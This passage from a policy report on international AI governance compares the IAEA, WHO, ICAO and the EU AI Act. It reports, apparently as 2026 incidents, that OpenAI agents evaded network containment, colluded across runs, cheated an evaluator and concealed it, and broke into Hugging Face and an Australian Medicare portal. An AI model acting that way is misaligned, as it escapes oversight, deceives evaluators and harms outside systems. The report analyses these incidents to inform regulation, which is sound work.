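The audits are less useful for detecting bad decisions by a capable regulator. The United States had scored well above the world average, yet its aviation authority approved the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the safety assessment to Boeing. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI organisation that certified countries instead of inspecting companies could similarly overlook a regulator that had a good law and enough staff but relied too heavily on a developer's own tests.

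### Smallpox and COVID-19

WHO achieved its greatest success, the eradication of smallpox, without the power to force inspections on anyone. When it intensified its campaign in 1967, the disease still killed about two million people a year. Health workers searched for cases, isolated patients and vaccinated the people around them. The Soviet Union had proposed the campaign and supplied large amounts of vaccine, and American experts led much of the work. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. International commissions visited the affected countries to check that the disease had gone, and WHO declared it eradicated in 1980.

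The biology of smallpox helped, because the disease does not persist in animals and gives survivors lasting immunity. It also causes a visible rash, so a searcher could usually tell whether a village had cases. Governments had little reason to keep WHO out, because each wanted to be rid of the disease. Some hid outbreaks to protect trade or tourism, but they gained nothing from smallpox itself.

WHO was in a much weaker position when COVID-19 emerged. Its staff noticed a public report of unusual pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and asked China for information the next day. China replied on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then, but China did not share a sequence with WHO for more than a week. The International Health Regulations, the treaty on disease outbreaks, require governments to report a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it,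 but do not let WHO enter a country without permission.

WHO staff visited Wuhan on 20 and 21 January 2020. A team studying the origin of the virus arrived a year later, and Chinese officials gave it summaries of the earliest known cases instead of the full patient data it requested. Inspectors with a right of entry could have established earlier how easily the virus passed between people, though they might not have stopped the pandemic, since the virus was already spreading. In May 2021 an independent panel recommended giving WHO the right to investigate outbreaks at short notice. Governments left this out of the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations and the 2025 Pandemic Agreement.

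### Four conditions

| Case | Something to count | Consent to inspection | Support from the strongest states | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Uranium and plutonium | By treaty, wider under the Additional Protocol | Strong after 1963, weaker over Iran | Lost nuclear supplies, possible sanctions |
| OPCW, declared stocks | Tonnes of chemical agents | By treaty | The United States and Russia both took part | Trade limits and, for Syria, a threat of force |
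| ICAO audits | Answers to standard questions | By agreement with each government | Strong | Lost air routes |
| WHO, smallpox | Cases | Usually given | The United States and the Soviet Union both helped | Little needed |
| WHO, COVID-19 | Cases, as governments reported them | Late and limited | Divided | Very little |

Inspectors did best when they had something definite to count, the host's consent, the support of the strongest states and a way to penalize refusal. Smallpox is a partial exception, because penalties matter less when every government wants the result. They matter more when a government or company could gain by hiding something.

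A body can meet most of these conditions and still fail, as the IAEA did in Iraq before 1991, when its inspections missed the country's secret nuclear weapons programme. The examples also include only organisations that governments managed to create, leaving out proposals such as the Baruch Plan that failed before anyone could test them. Even so, it is useful to ask whether a body governing frontier AI would meet each condition.

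### How frontier AI compares

Inspectors could count chips and measure computation, but these are only indirect signs of danger. A kilogram of uranium-235 will be just as useful for a bomb in 20 years, whereas a computing threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. AI has no equivalent of the significant quantity, because a model's test results depend on what the testers ask, which tools they give it and how hard they try to make it succeed.

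Disagreements over measurement persist even when outsiders see confidential evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, reviewed part of a February 2026 report in which Anthropic assessed the risks from AI that automates research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that a survey of how staff used the models had too small a sample, and questions too coarse, to reveal much about overall risk. IAEA inspectors can weigh a uranium cylinder directly and don't have to rely on a staff survey to establish its weight.

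Some companies have consented to a surprising amount of inspection. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether two of its Claude models might commit sabotage. METR (2025) asked for more evidence and received it in writing and in conversation. In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The access included the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out while working on a task. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR also investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated.

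This is deeper access than the IAEA's first inspectors had to reactors, and it shows that at least some AI companies will let outsiders look inside. But the companies agreed to it voluntarily, and no Chinese developer took part in the pilot. An evaluator who sees only the models and documents a company provides is in much the same position as the inspectors in Iraq before 1991, who could check what the government had declared but not whether it had declared everything.

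Evaluators also cannot always show the public what they saw. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not review whether omitting it was appropriate. METR used internal data in a later assessment of how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The IAEA also keeps company secrets, but it reports its conclusions to a board of governments that can demand an explanation from the country concerned. METR can publish its doubts, leaving readers to decide how much to trust it.

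A global AI regulator has little support from the strongest states. Fischer concluded that the effectiveness of IAEA safeguards had depended mostly on American initiatives and support, and the current US administration rejects such a regulator. The Soviet Union's reversal in 1963 shows that governments can change position quickly when they begin to fear what their rivals might build.

An AI company that refuses an outside evaluator usually faces little more than bad publicity, but the European Union is an important exception. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's authority comes from control of a large market. The American and Japanese decisions that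 hurt Thai airlines relied on the same leverage, as does the trade ban in the proposal for an International AI Organization.

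## Whether rules by sector can reach general-purpose models

One way to test the sectoral approach is to follow a frontier model from training to use in a hospital and ask who outside the company has a say at each stage. The international agencies with the strongest powers get involved last, after someone has built the model into a product.

### The stages of a model's life

A developer first trains a model to predict text and other data, then trains it further by rewarding it for completing tasks. The model may learn to score well without doing what the developer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking, or it may learn to interfere with the scoring itself. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, explains how such training can produce goals that conflict with human intentions.

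The company's staff then use the model, often to write software and run experiments. Around the same time, testers from the developer, government institutes and private firms look for dangerous abilities. Testing also carries risks. The News reports that a configuration error by Irregular, a private testing firm, let OpenAI's agents connect to the internet.

Developers release a model in one of two ways. They can offer it by subscription and keep it on computers they control, which lets them watch for misuse and change or withdraw the model. Or they can publish the weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Either way, customers can connect the model to other software and let it work as an agent, or build it into a product for one sector.

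| Stage | Main risks | International body with a mandate | What the body can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Dangerous abilities, unwanted goals, theft of the weights | UN scientific panel; UNESCO | Assess the evidence; recommend ethical principles |
| Use inside the company | Accidents with agents, research that outsiders cannot see | None with a specific mandate | – |
| Testing before release | Missed abilities, tests that affect outside systems | The international evaluation network | Compare test methods, with no right to see a model |
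| Release by subscription | Misuse by customers, sudden changes or loss of access | ITU, for technical standards | Publish voluntary standards |
| Release as weights | Removal of safeguards, no possibility of recall | None with a specific mandate | – |
| Action as an agent | Intrusion into other systems, errors that cross borders | Interpol, for crime | Help police forces share information |
| Use in a hospital | Wrong diagnoses or doses | WHO | Advise governments and companies |
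| Use in a bank | Fraud, many banks failing in the same way | Financial Stability Board | Agree on policies that members may turn into rules |
| Use in an aircraft | Unsafe decisions in flight | ICAO | Set standards that bind states unless they opt out; audit states |

None of the bodies in the first six rows can require a developer to do anything. ICAO has the strongest powers in the table, but they apply to states, which then regulate airlines and aircraft makers.

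Domestic law can fill some of these gaps. In 2025, for example, California passed a law requiring large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. An empty row in the table therefore marks a gap in international governance, and showing that an international body should fill it requires further argument.

### A medical product built on a frontier model

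Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that reads patients' notes and suggests diagnoses, and that it rents a frontier model to do the reading. In the European Union the program would normally count as a medical device, and the company would have to do the following:

1. State the program's intended purpose, which determines how strict the rules are.
2. Collect clinical evidence that the program works for that purpose.
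3. Submit the evidence and its own quality controls to a "notified body", an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess devices.
4. Monitor the program once hospitals are using it, and report serious incidents to national authorities.

These rules work even if nobody understands how the model works internally. If the program misses one case of sepsis in ten, a clinical study can reveal it, no matter who trained the model or how. The notified body can refuse a certificate, so the company has a strong reason to press the model's developer for information.

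International bodies have a supporting role. WHO publishes guidance that national regulators can use. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of national authorities, agreed in January 2025 on ten principles for developing devices that use machine learning. Neither the guidance nor the principles are binding, but the regulators who take part can already keep a product off the market.

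Updates are harder to handle because a clinical study tests one version of a program, and the developer of a rented model may replace that version a few months later. The US Food and Drug Administration lets companies get advance approval for a plan of future changes to an AI device. This works for changes the device maker controls, but it helps much less when a supplier changes the model for its own reasons or when the model becomes unavailable, as two of Anthropic's did after the US export ban in June 2026.

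Relying on the intended purpose leaves a wider gap. A doctor who pastes the same notes into a general chatbot may get the same wrong answer from the same model, but if the developer has never presented the chatbot as a medical product, the four steps may never begin. Hospitals can forbid their staff to use chatbots this way, but they can't forbid their patients to do so.

### OpenAI's agents in outside systems

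AI agents at OpenAI caused security problems in 2026 before there was any product to regulate. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions between May and July. They communicated across runs that were supposed to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and of Hugging Face's, and no human directed the individual steps. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, attributes the intrusion to an attempt to cheat on a cybersecurity test and reports that the agents stole no customer data.

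Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that three conditions had come together: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. These conditions help show who might have intervened, and when.

The goal and the ability both came from training. No sectoral agency examines how developers reward their models. It also isn't obvious what a rule on rewards would require, since researchers do not yet know how to reliably prevent unwanted goals.

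The test environment would have been easier to fix. The panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI's tests lacked basic cybersecurity precautions. The international evaluation network or a standards body such as ISO could have published requirements for isolating dangerous tests, and still could, but neither could have made OpenAI follow them.

Once the agents reached Hugging Face, the event resembled an ordinary cyberattack. Hugging Face could defend itself and go to the police, and the Budapest Convention and Interpol help police cooperate across borders. But police look for a person who meant to commit a crime, and nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face. There is also no UN agency that regulates companies that host AI models.

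Investigations came afterwards and were mostly voluntary. Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on 26 August. By then, members of the US Congress had demanded testimony, according to the OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). The UN panel then drew on the companies' disclosures and METR's investigation for its brief.

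### Eighty-four days in Australia

A separate intrusion came to light during the review that followed. On 18 June an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said at a press conference that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). The portal held non-sensitive data on topics such as spending, and he did not believe that the agent had reached personal information, though investigations were continuing. Compton (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* that OpenAI's own review found no evidence of access to patient records.

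TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that the agent was researching public spending on medicines during an internal exercise. The agent had no connection with any health product.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) assembles the timeline from press reports and OpenAI's account, and counts four Australian government systems that the model reached. OpenAI says it discovered the activity in mid-August. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, in an email to a public inbox. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, read the email the next day. They informed the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity, on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

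WHO had no role, although the target belonged to a health system. WHO's guidance on AI covers tools for medicine and public health, while a poorly protected statistics portal is a matter for cybersecurity staff. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, describes gaps in Australia's own defences and oversight, so a better-protected portal might have made other measures unnecessary.

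A central body could have shortened the delay. If it had required developers to report intrusions quickly and kept a list of contacts in each country, Australia might have known in August. It could not have passed on a report in June or July because, by OpenAI's account, the company had not yet noticed the intrusion. Finding it sooner would have required an inspector to search OpenAI's records.

Governments could get much of the reporting benefit more easily. Cybersecurity teams in many countries already exchange warnings through the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. OpenAI could have phoned the Signals Directorate without any treaty. Australia lacked a rule requiring the company to do so, and Australian or American law could supply one.

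The case for collecting such reports internationally is stronger. The UN panel points out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. For example, Australia saw an odd intrusion into a minor portal, but only someone who also knew about the incident at Hugging Face could see that a developer's agents were repeatedly going beyond the limits of their exercises.

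### Whether companies' liability would be enough

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the UN panel's brief treats the Hugging Face attack primarily as a failure of model alignment. They consider it a failure of corporate oversight, and argue that the panel presented a company's conduct as a technical mystery and sidelined corporate liability, a well-tested remedy.

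The critics have a point about responsibility. OpenAI chose the tests, ran the agents and controlled the network, and a court doesn't need a theory of machine goals to judge whether the company took reasonable care. If liability can address the problem, neither a sectoral nor a central agency is essential. Their criticism of the panel is less fair on the facts, since the panel did name the missing cybersecurity precautions.

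Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, doubts that liability can fill this role. Around 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and courts usually look for one actor, one action and one harm. Because the agents all belonged to one company, a claimant would at least know whom to sue. The difficulty would be serious if they had belonged to dozens of companies. An injured party abroad would still have to find a court with jurisdiction and obtain the company's records. Compensation is also a poor remedy for harm large enough to bankrupt the company.

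### What METR found inside Anthropic

The agents caused visible damage outside the company, but developers' use of AI in their own research could matter more and leave no victim to complain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

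METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

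Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

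Rules that apply only once a hospital, bank or airline uses an AI system have a real weakness, because they can miss problems that arise during development. If AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, a fault in one model could carry over into the next before any customer uses either. A medical regulator would see only the finished product, and would have neither a reason to ask about the progress of the developer's research nor the staff to assess the answer.

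But METR measured speed rather than harm. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. It differed from Anthropic in thinking that those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold, at which Anthropic's own policy calls for more care. The evidence also concerns only one company, which was unusually willing to let outsiders in.

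The study therefore supports oversight of developers before release, whether national or international. The US government could order the same access now, but other governments would then have to rely on American conclusions. Although Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. An international inspectorate would need at least that right, and preferably a way to show the redacted evidence to its members' experts in confidence.

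### Two layers in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for regulating AI sorted systems by use, such as recruitment or medical diagnosis. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators added separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. The resulting AI Act of 2024 comes closest to a working trial of a design in which one authority oversees models and many others oversee uses.

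| | Model layer | Use layer |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | Developers of general-purpose models | Makers and users of systems the Act classes as high-risk |
| Main duties | Documentation and information for customers; for the most capable models, also risk assessment, testing, security and incident reports | Risk management, suitable data, record-keeping and human oversight |
| Who enforces them | The European Commission, through its AI Office | National authorities, including financial supervisors for many uses in banking |
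| Position in December 2026 | Duties apply; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the most capable group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that level or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore hear about a model before training ends. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

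The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed the rules on uses of AI. Duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring would have begun on 2 August 2026. According to *The National Law Review*, they will now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, will begin on 2 August 2028. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready and several countries had not yet appointed their authorities.

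The layer with one enforcer started on schedule, while the use layer, which has dozens, did not. Supporters of a central body may like this result, though the use layer also has the harder job because it needs detailed standards for many different activities. Europe still has sector rules in the meantime. The diagnostic program in the earlier example must still pass the ordinary tests for medical devices. Aircraft stay mainly under aviation law, and the Commission must take the AI Act into account when it writes new aviation rules.

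The connections between the layers are the most useful part of the design for anyone planning an international version, because they give a fault discovered in a hospital, for example, a route back to the model's developer. The developer must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. If a national authority investigating a high-risk system cannot get information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it. A company that builds on a model can also complain to the AI Office about the developer.

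The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model once they know of it. In 2026, OpenAI took more than three weeks to tell Australia about an intrusion into a statistics portal. The Act might not have shortened that delay, because reports under the code go to European authorities, who have no duty to inform Australia, and a lawyer could dispute whether the intrusion was serious enough to count.

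The Act also covers little of what happens inside a company. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Developers who sign the code agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, but only for models they intend to sell in Europe. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers could largely avoid the Act's rules on models, and METR's findings suggest that such a model might be the one that needs monitoring.

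Agents raise another difficulty. Fortunato compares the Act's focus on single models to the way regulators examined single banks before the 2008 crisis and missed the weakness of the whole system. Bellogín, Giudici and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Systemic Risks Associated with Agentic AI* that the Act only partially addresses the risks of interacting agents. The UN panel also thinks the governance challenge is moving from models to agents. Testing one model in isolation would probably not have revealed what a thousand copies would do with a shared message board.

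### What buyers and sector regulators can demand

A regulator that controls a valuable market can make demands far up the supply chain, which gives supporters of the sectoral approach a good answer to the charge that sector rules arrive too late. Aviation authorities already make such demands of the makers of engines and flight software, and a hospital can refuse a program if the model behind it doesn't meet certain conditions.

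Finance offers the strongest example. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, European financial supervisors identify and directly oversee technology companies that many banks depend on. They can demand information, inspect premises and fine a supplier that refuses. If a supplier ignores their recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, require banks to stop using it. The supervisors' first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, but nothing in the law prevents a later list from including them.

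Powers like these let sectoral regulators reach the developer, but within limits. Financial supervisors care whether a service is secure and will keep running. They have no reason to ask whether the same model could help somebody make a pathogen, and a bank's contract gives them no basis for inspecting research that never becomes part of the service. Conditions on suppliers also do little about downloadable weights, since a hospital that runs a free model on its own computers may have no contract with the developer.

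Bargaining power also varies. A group of large banks can insist on an audit, while a clinic in a small country has to accept the standard terms or go without. WHO could improve the clinic's position by prequalifying medical AI products as it does vaccines, so that agencies buying for many countries would all ask for the same evidence. But if every sector did this, regulators would soon want a common certificate for shared matters such as security and the isolation of tests, which would require a body to issue it.

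A central body would lack the sectors' expertise. For example, a tester has to know which doses are dangerous for which patients, and watch how tired doctors use a program at night, to notice that the program confuses micrograms with milligrams. A central certificate might do harm if hospitals took it as proof that a model was fit for medicine.

Testing a model in a frontier laboratory cannot settle many of the questions that AI raises in aviation. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) considers air taxis that fly without a pilot on board. A computer may be able to calculate a new route in bad weather, but regulators also have to decide whether it has the authority to take that route, who bears the risk and who is responsible if the decision causes harm. ICAO's members have been arguing about similar questions for decades.

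The practical difficulty is connecting expertise in each sector with expertise in the models. Within the EU, a medical regulator that suspects a fault in the underlying model can ask the AI Office for information, and the AI Office can compel the developer to answer. WHO has no equivalent body to ask. If a hospital in Nairobi traced a series of wrong doses to a fault in a frontier model, it could tell the Kenyan authorities and the developer, but there is no international procedure for warning the banks and airlines that use the same model.

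## Whether the countries that matter would join

An international procedure for warnings about a faulty model would do little good if the developer's government didn't take part. Most leading AI developers are in the United States or China. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, both governments signed a declaration that acknowledged the risks of frontier AI but imposed no duties. Neither has joined an international agreement that would bind frontier developers.

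### Depth and breadth in numbers

Scholars had noticed that states obey most of the treaties they sign, and had concluded that treaties rarely need penalties. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that states often obey because a treaty requires little of them. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes members depart from what they would have done without it. A member gains more by breaking a deep treaty than a shallow one, so the others need a heavier penalty to deter violations. Some governments will foresee these demands and penalties and stay out, leaving the treaty with fewer members.

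In an invented example, frontier AI creates 100 units of risk a year. Developers in country A create 50, those in country B 30, and those in all other countries 20. A strict treaty that requires independent tests before training and release would cut the risk from each member country by 80%, while a mild treaty that only requires developers to publish safety plans would cut it by 15%.

| Treaty | Who joins | Risk covered | Cut for members | Total cut |
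|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Everyone except A and B | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Mild | Everyone | 100 | 15% | 15 |
| Strict | Everyone except A | 50 | 80% | 40 |

The first two treaties do almost equally well. The strict one is better whenever its members account for more than about 19% of the risk (15 divided by 80), and it becomes far better when B joins.

Some complications could change the result. If companies would have published most of their safety plans anyway, the mild treaty adds only the remainder, perhaps 5 units instead of 15. If developers respond to the strict treaty by moving to A, and a quarter of the risk it removes reappears there, its total falls from 16 to 12.

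The third and more serious complication is that the table is based on the assumption that each developer adds its own share of the risk. This is roughly true of accidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. But if a single downloadable model could help anyone make a pathogen, one careless developer outside the treaty might be enough to cause the harm, and neither treaty would protect people well. Such dangers require an agreement that is both strict and universal, which governments are more likely to achieve on one narrow subject, such as biological weapons, than on frontier AI as a whole.

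In a later article, *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), the same three scholars suggested a way to ease the trade-off. The most willing states write deep rules first and admit others only when they are ready to accept those rules. The European Union grew roughly this way. For AI, the drawback is that the most willing states have few of the leading developers, so the early members would remove little risk until others joined.

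### Who belongs to what

The table shows membership in early December 2026. The figures for the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models are those the President of Finland published on 21 September.

| Arrangement | Members | United States | China | Some other hosts of AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission | No | No | Canada, Germany |
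| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 founding members | No | Yes | Russia |
| Paris declaration | 9 governments, plus companies and civil society groups | No | No | Canada, France, Japan, United Kingdom |
| International evaluation network | 9 founding countries and the European Commission | Yes | No | Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | Entitled to take part, but opposed the panel | Yes | All |
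| WHO | Nearly every country | Left in January 2026 | Yes | All |
| UNESCO | Nearly every country | Leaves on 31 December 2026 | Yes | All |
| ITU, ICAO and IMO | Nearly every country | Yes | Yes | All |
| Financial Stability Board | 24 countries and jurisdictions | Yes | Yes | Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom |

Both governments belong to the older bodies for telecommunications, aviation, shipping and finance, but none of these has authority over the development of frontier models. Apart from the UN's panel and dialogue, the newer initiatives specifically on AI include at most one of the two. The General Assembly appointed the panel's experts in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel can work without American approval, but it will find it harder to influence the government with the most authority over frontier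 developers.

The sectoral approach has an advantage in membership, but only in how many countries already belong to the agencies. Governments joined to keep aircraft flying and telephones connected, and they have never agreed to let the agencies inspect an AI company.

### What WAICO is

China is the only one of the two that has founded a treaty organisation for AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, as Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) reported. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026.

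Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African countries, including Ethiopia and Cameroon, and twelve Asian countries, including Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. China brings the total to 29. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

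Several founders are close partners of Beijing, but Brazil and Indonesia are large democracies that deal with both powers. Kazakhstan has joined more than one camp. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in July that WAICO could become a leading institution for global AI, and in September he signed the Call, which asks UN members to explore creating another institution.

The agreement describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the organisation aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI and to keep the technology's development beneficial, safe and fair. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary by the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, gives the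 main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software, and lists wider access to AI among the objectives.

WAICO's only organs are a Council of member states, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council can also set up working groups and admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, as SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* explains. An American or European delegation could therefore attend without joining.

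Under WAICO's voting rules, as the international lawyer Magliveras (2026) describes them, two-thirds of all members must be present, and they first try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision. With 38 members, a meeting would need 26, and 18 of those could outvote the other eight. On paper, then, a coalition of smaller states could outvote China. Magliveras expects these rules to cause some problems in WAICO's early stages. A two-thirds quorum is hard for a new organisation to meet, because governments that sign to please the host may not send anyone to meetings.

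Signing a treaty of this kind does not usually bind a state until it ratifies. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify. According to Xinhua, he described this as a commitment to the process of setting WAICO up and promised to help bring it into operation. Chinese officials speak of WAICO as founded, but they were still setting it up in November.

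### China's account of it

Chinese leaders present WAICO mainly as help for poorer countries. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), President Xi Jinping called it an answer to "the call of the Global South". Guo said it would focus on practical cooperation and on building those countries' capacity. Alongside the launch, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that he also offered cooperation centres to groups such as the African Union and the Arab League, and an AI weather-warning system to 30 countries.

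These are China's own pledges, so they do not depend on WAICO's budget. They also meet a real need, because the main AI initiatives outside the UN have left out many poorer countries. But training courses will not restrain frontier developers in China or the United States.

WAICO is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although China has said it supports the UN as the main channel for AI governance. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi announced in 2023. His presence gave WAICO some legitimacy but created no legal tie to the UN. WAICO could still become a specialized agency by negotiating an agreement with the UN.

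China also supported international governance at the Security Council on 23 September. The Center on International Cooperation describes China's position as the opposite of the American one, which makes China the more promising partner for a central body. But China has not offered to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories, which would be a much bigger commitment than supporting global governance in a speech.

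Outside observers see other motives. CEIAS, a think tank on Asian affairs, argues that WAICO may help China more by giving it additional partners and a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN than by shaping the rules. It adds that abrupt changes in American policy on access to Anthropic's models may make China look like the steadier supplier. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's offer to lead would attract little support without models like Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released just before the conference.

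### A central body or another forum

Like a central AI body, WAICO has its own treaty, members and governing council, and it deals with AI in every field. But it lacks authority over advanced AI, so for now it is better described as a forum with a treaty and a development programme. Of the five functions of governance, its reported work covers only standards, and harmonising standards does not require developers to meet them.

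WAICO could become stricter over time. The IAEA also started slowly, and got a serious inspection system only after the Soviet Union came to support one in 1963. WAICO's council can create subsidiary bodies by a two-thirds vote, so it could set up one for safety testing. However, both superpowers already belonged to the IAEA when it changed, whereas the United States does not want to join an organisation that China founded and hosts. If American companies stayed outside, a stricter WAICO would restrain only Chinese ones, and Beijing would have little reason to want that.

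WAICO may also make a universal body harder to create, because its members have a headquarters and a secretariat to defend and Western governments can say they have their own network. But two organisations that wrote compatible tests could recognise each other's results, much as national regulators do with medicines.

### What American departures have cost

The United States has also been leaving organisations it helped to build. President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. Argentina announced that it would leave too. The United States had supplied roughly a sixth of WHO's money. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff. Other members agreed to raise their fixed dues by 20%, which replaced only part of the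 loss.

The United States will leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026, for the third time. This should be easier for the agency to survive than the loss of American funding in 2011, because American money now makes up about 8% of its budget, compared with 22% of its regular budget then. UNESCO can also produce AI standards without the United States, as it did in 2021, when its members adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI during the second American absence. Dozens of governments use the Recommendation, but it is hard to find an American developer that has changed a model because of it.

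In January 2026 Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 66 more organisations, 31 of them parts of the UN. The list included the UN climate convention, UN Women and the UN Chief Executives Board, which produced the white paper on AI governance. States are not members of the Board, so withdrawing from it means ending support and participation. The United States also owed more than $2 billion to the UN's regular budget in early 2026. The UN's scientific panel and its dialogue rely on the Secretariat, so unpaid American dues can weaken them even without an American decision about AI.

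The United States has left some international bodies but stayed in ITU, ICAO and IMO, where leaving would hurt American companies or reduce its influence over standards they depend on. It would be less likely to leave an AI body that offered companies a similar benefit, such as a single test accepted in every market.

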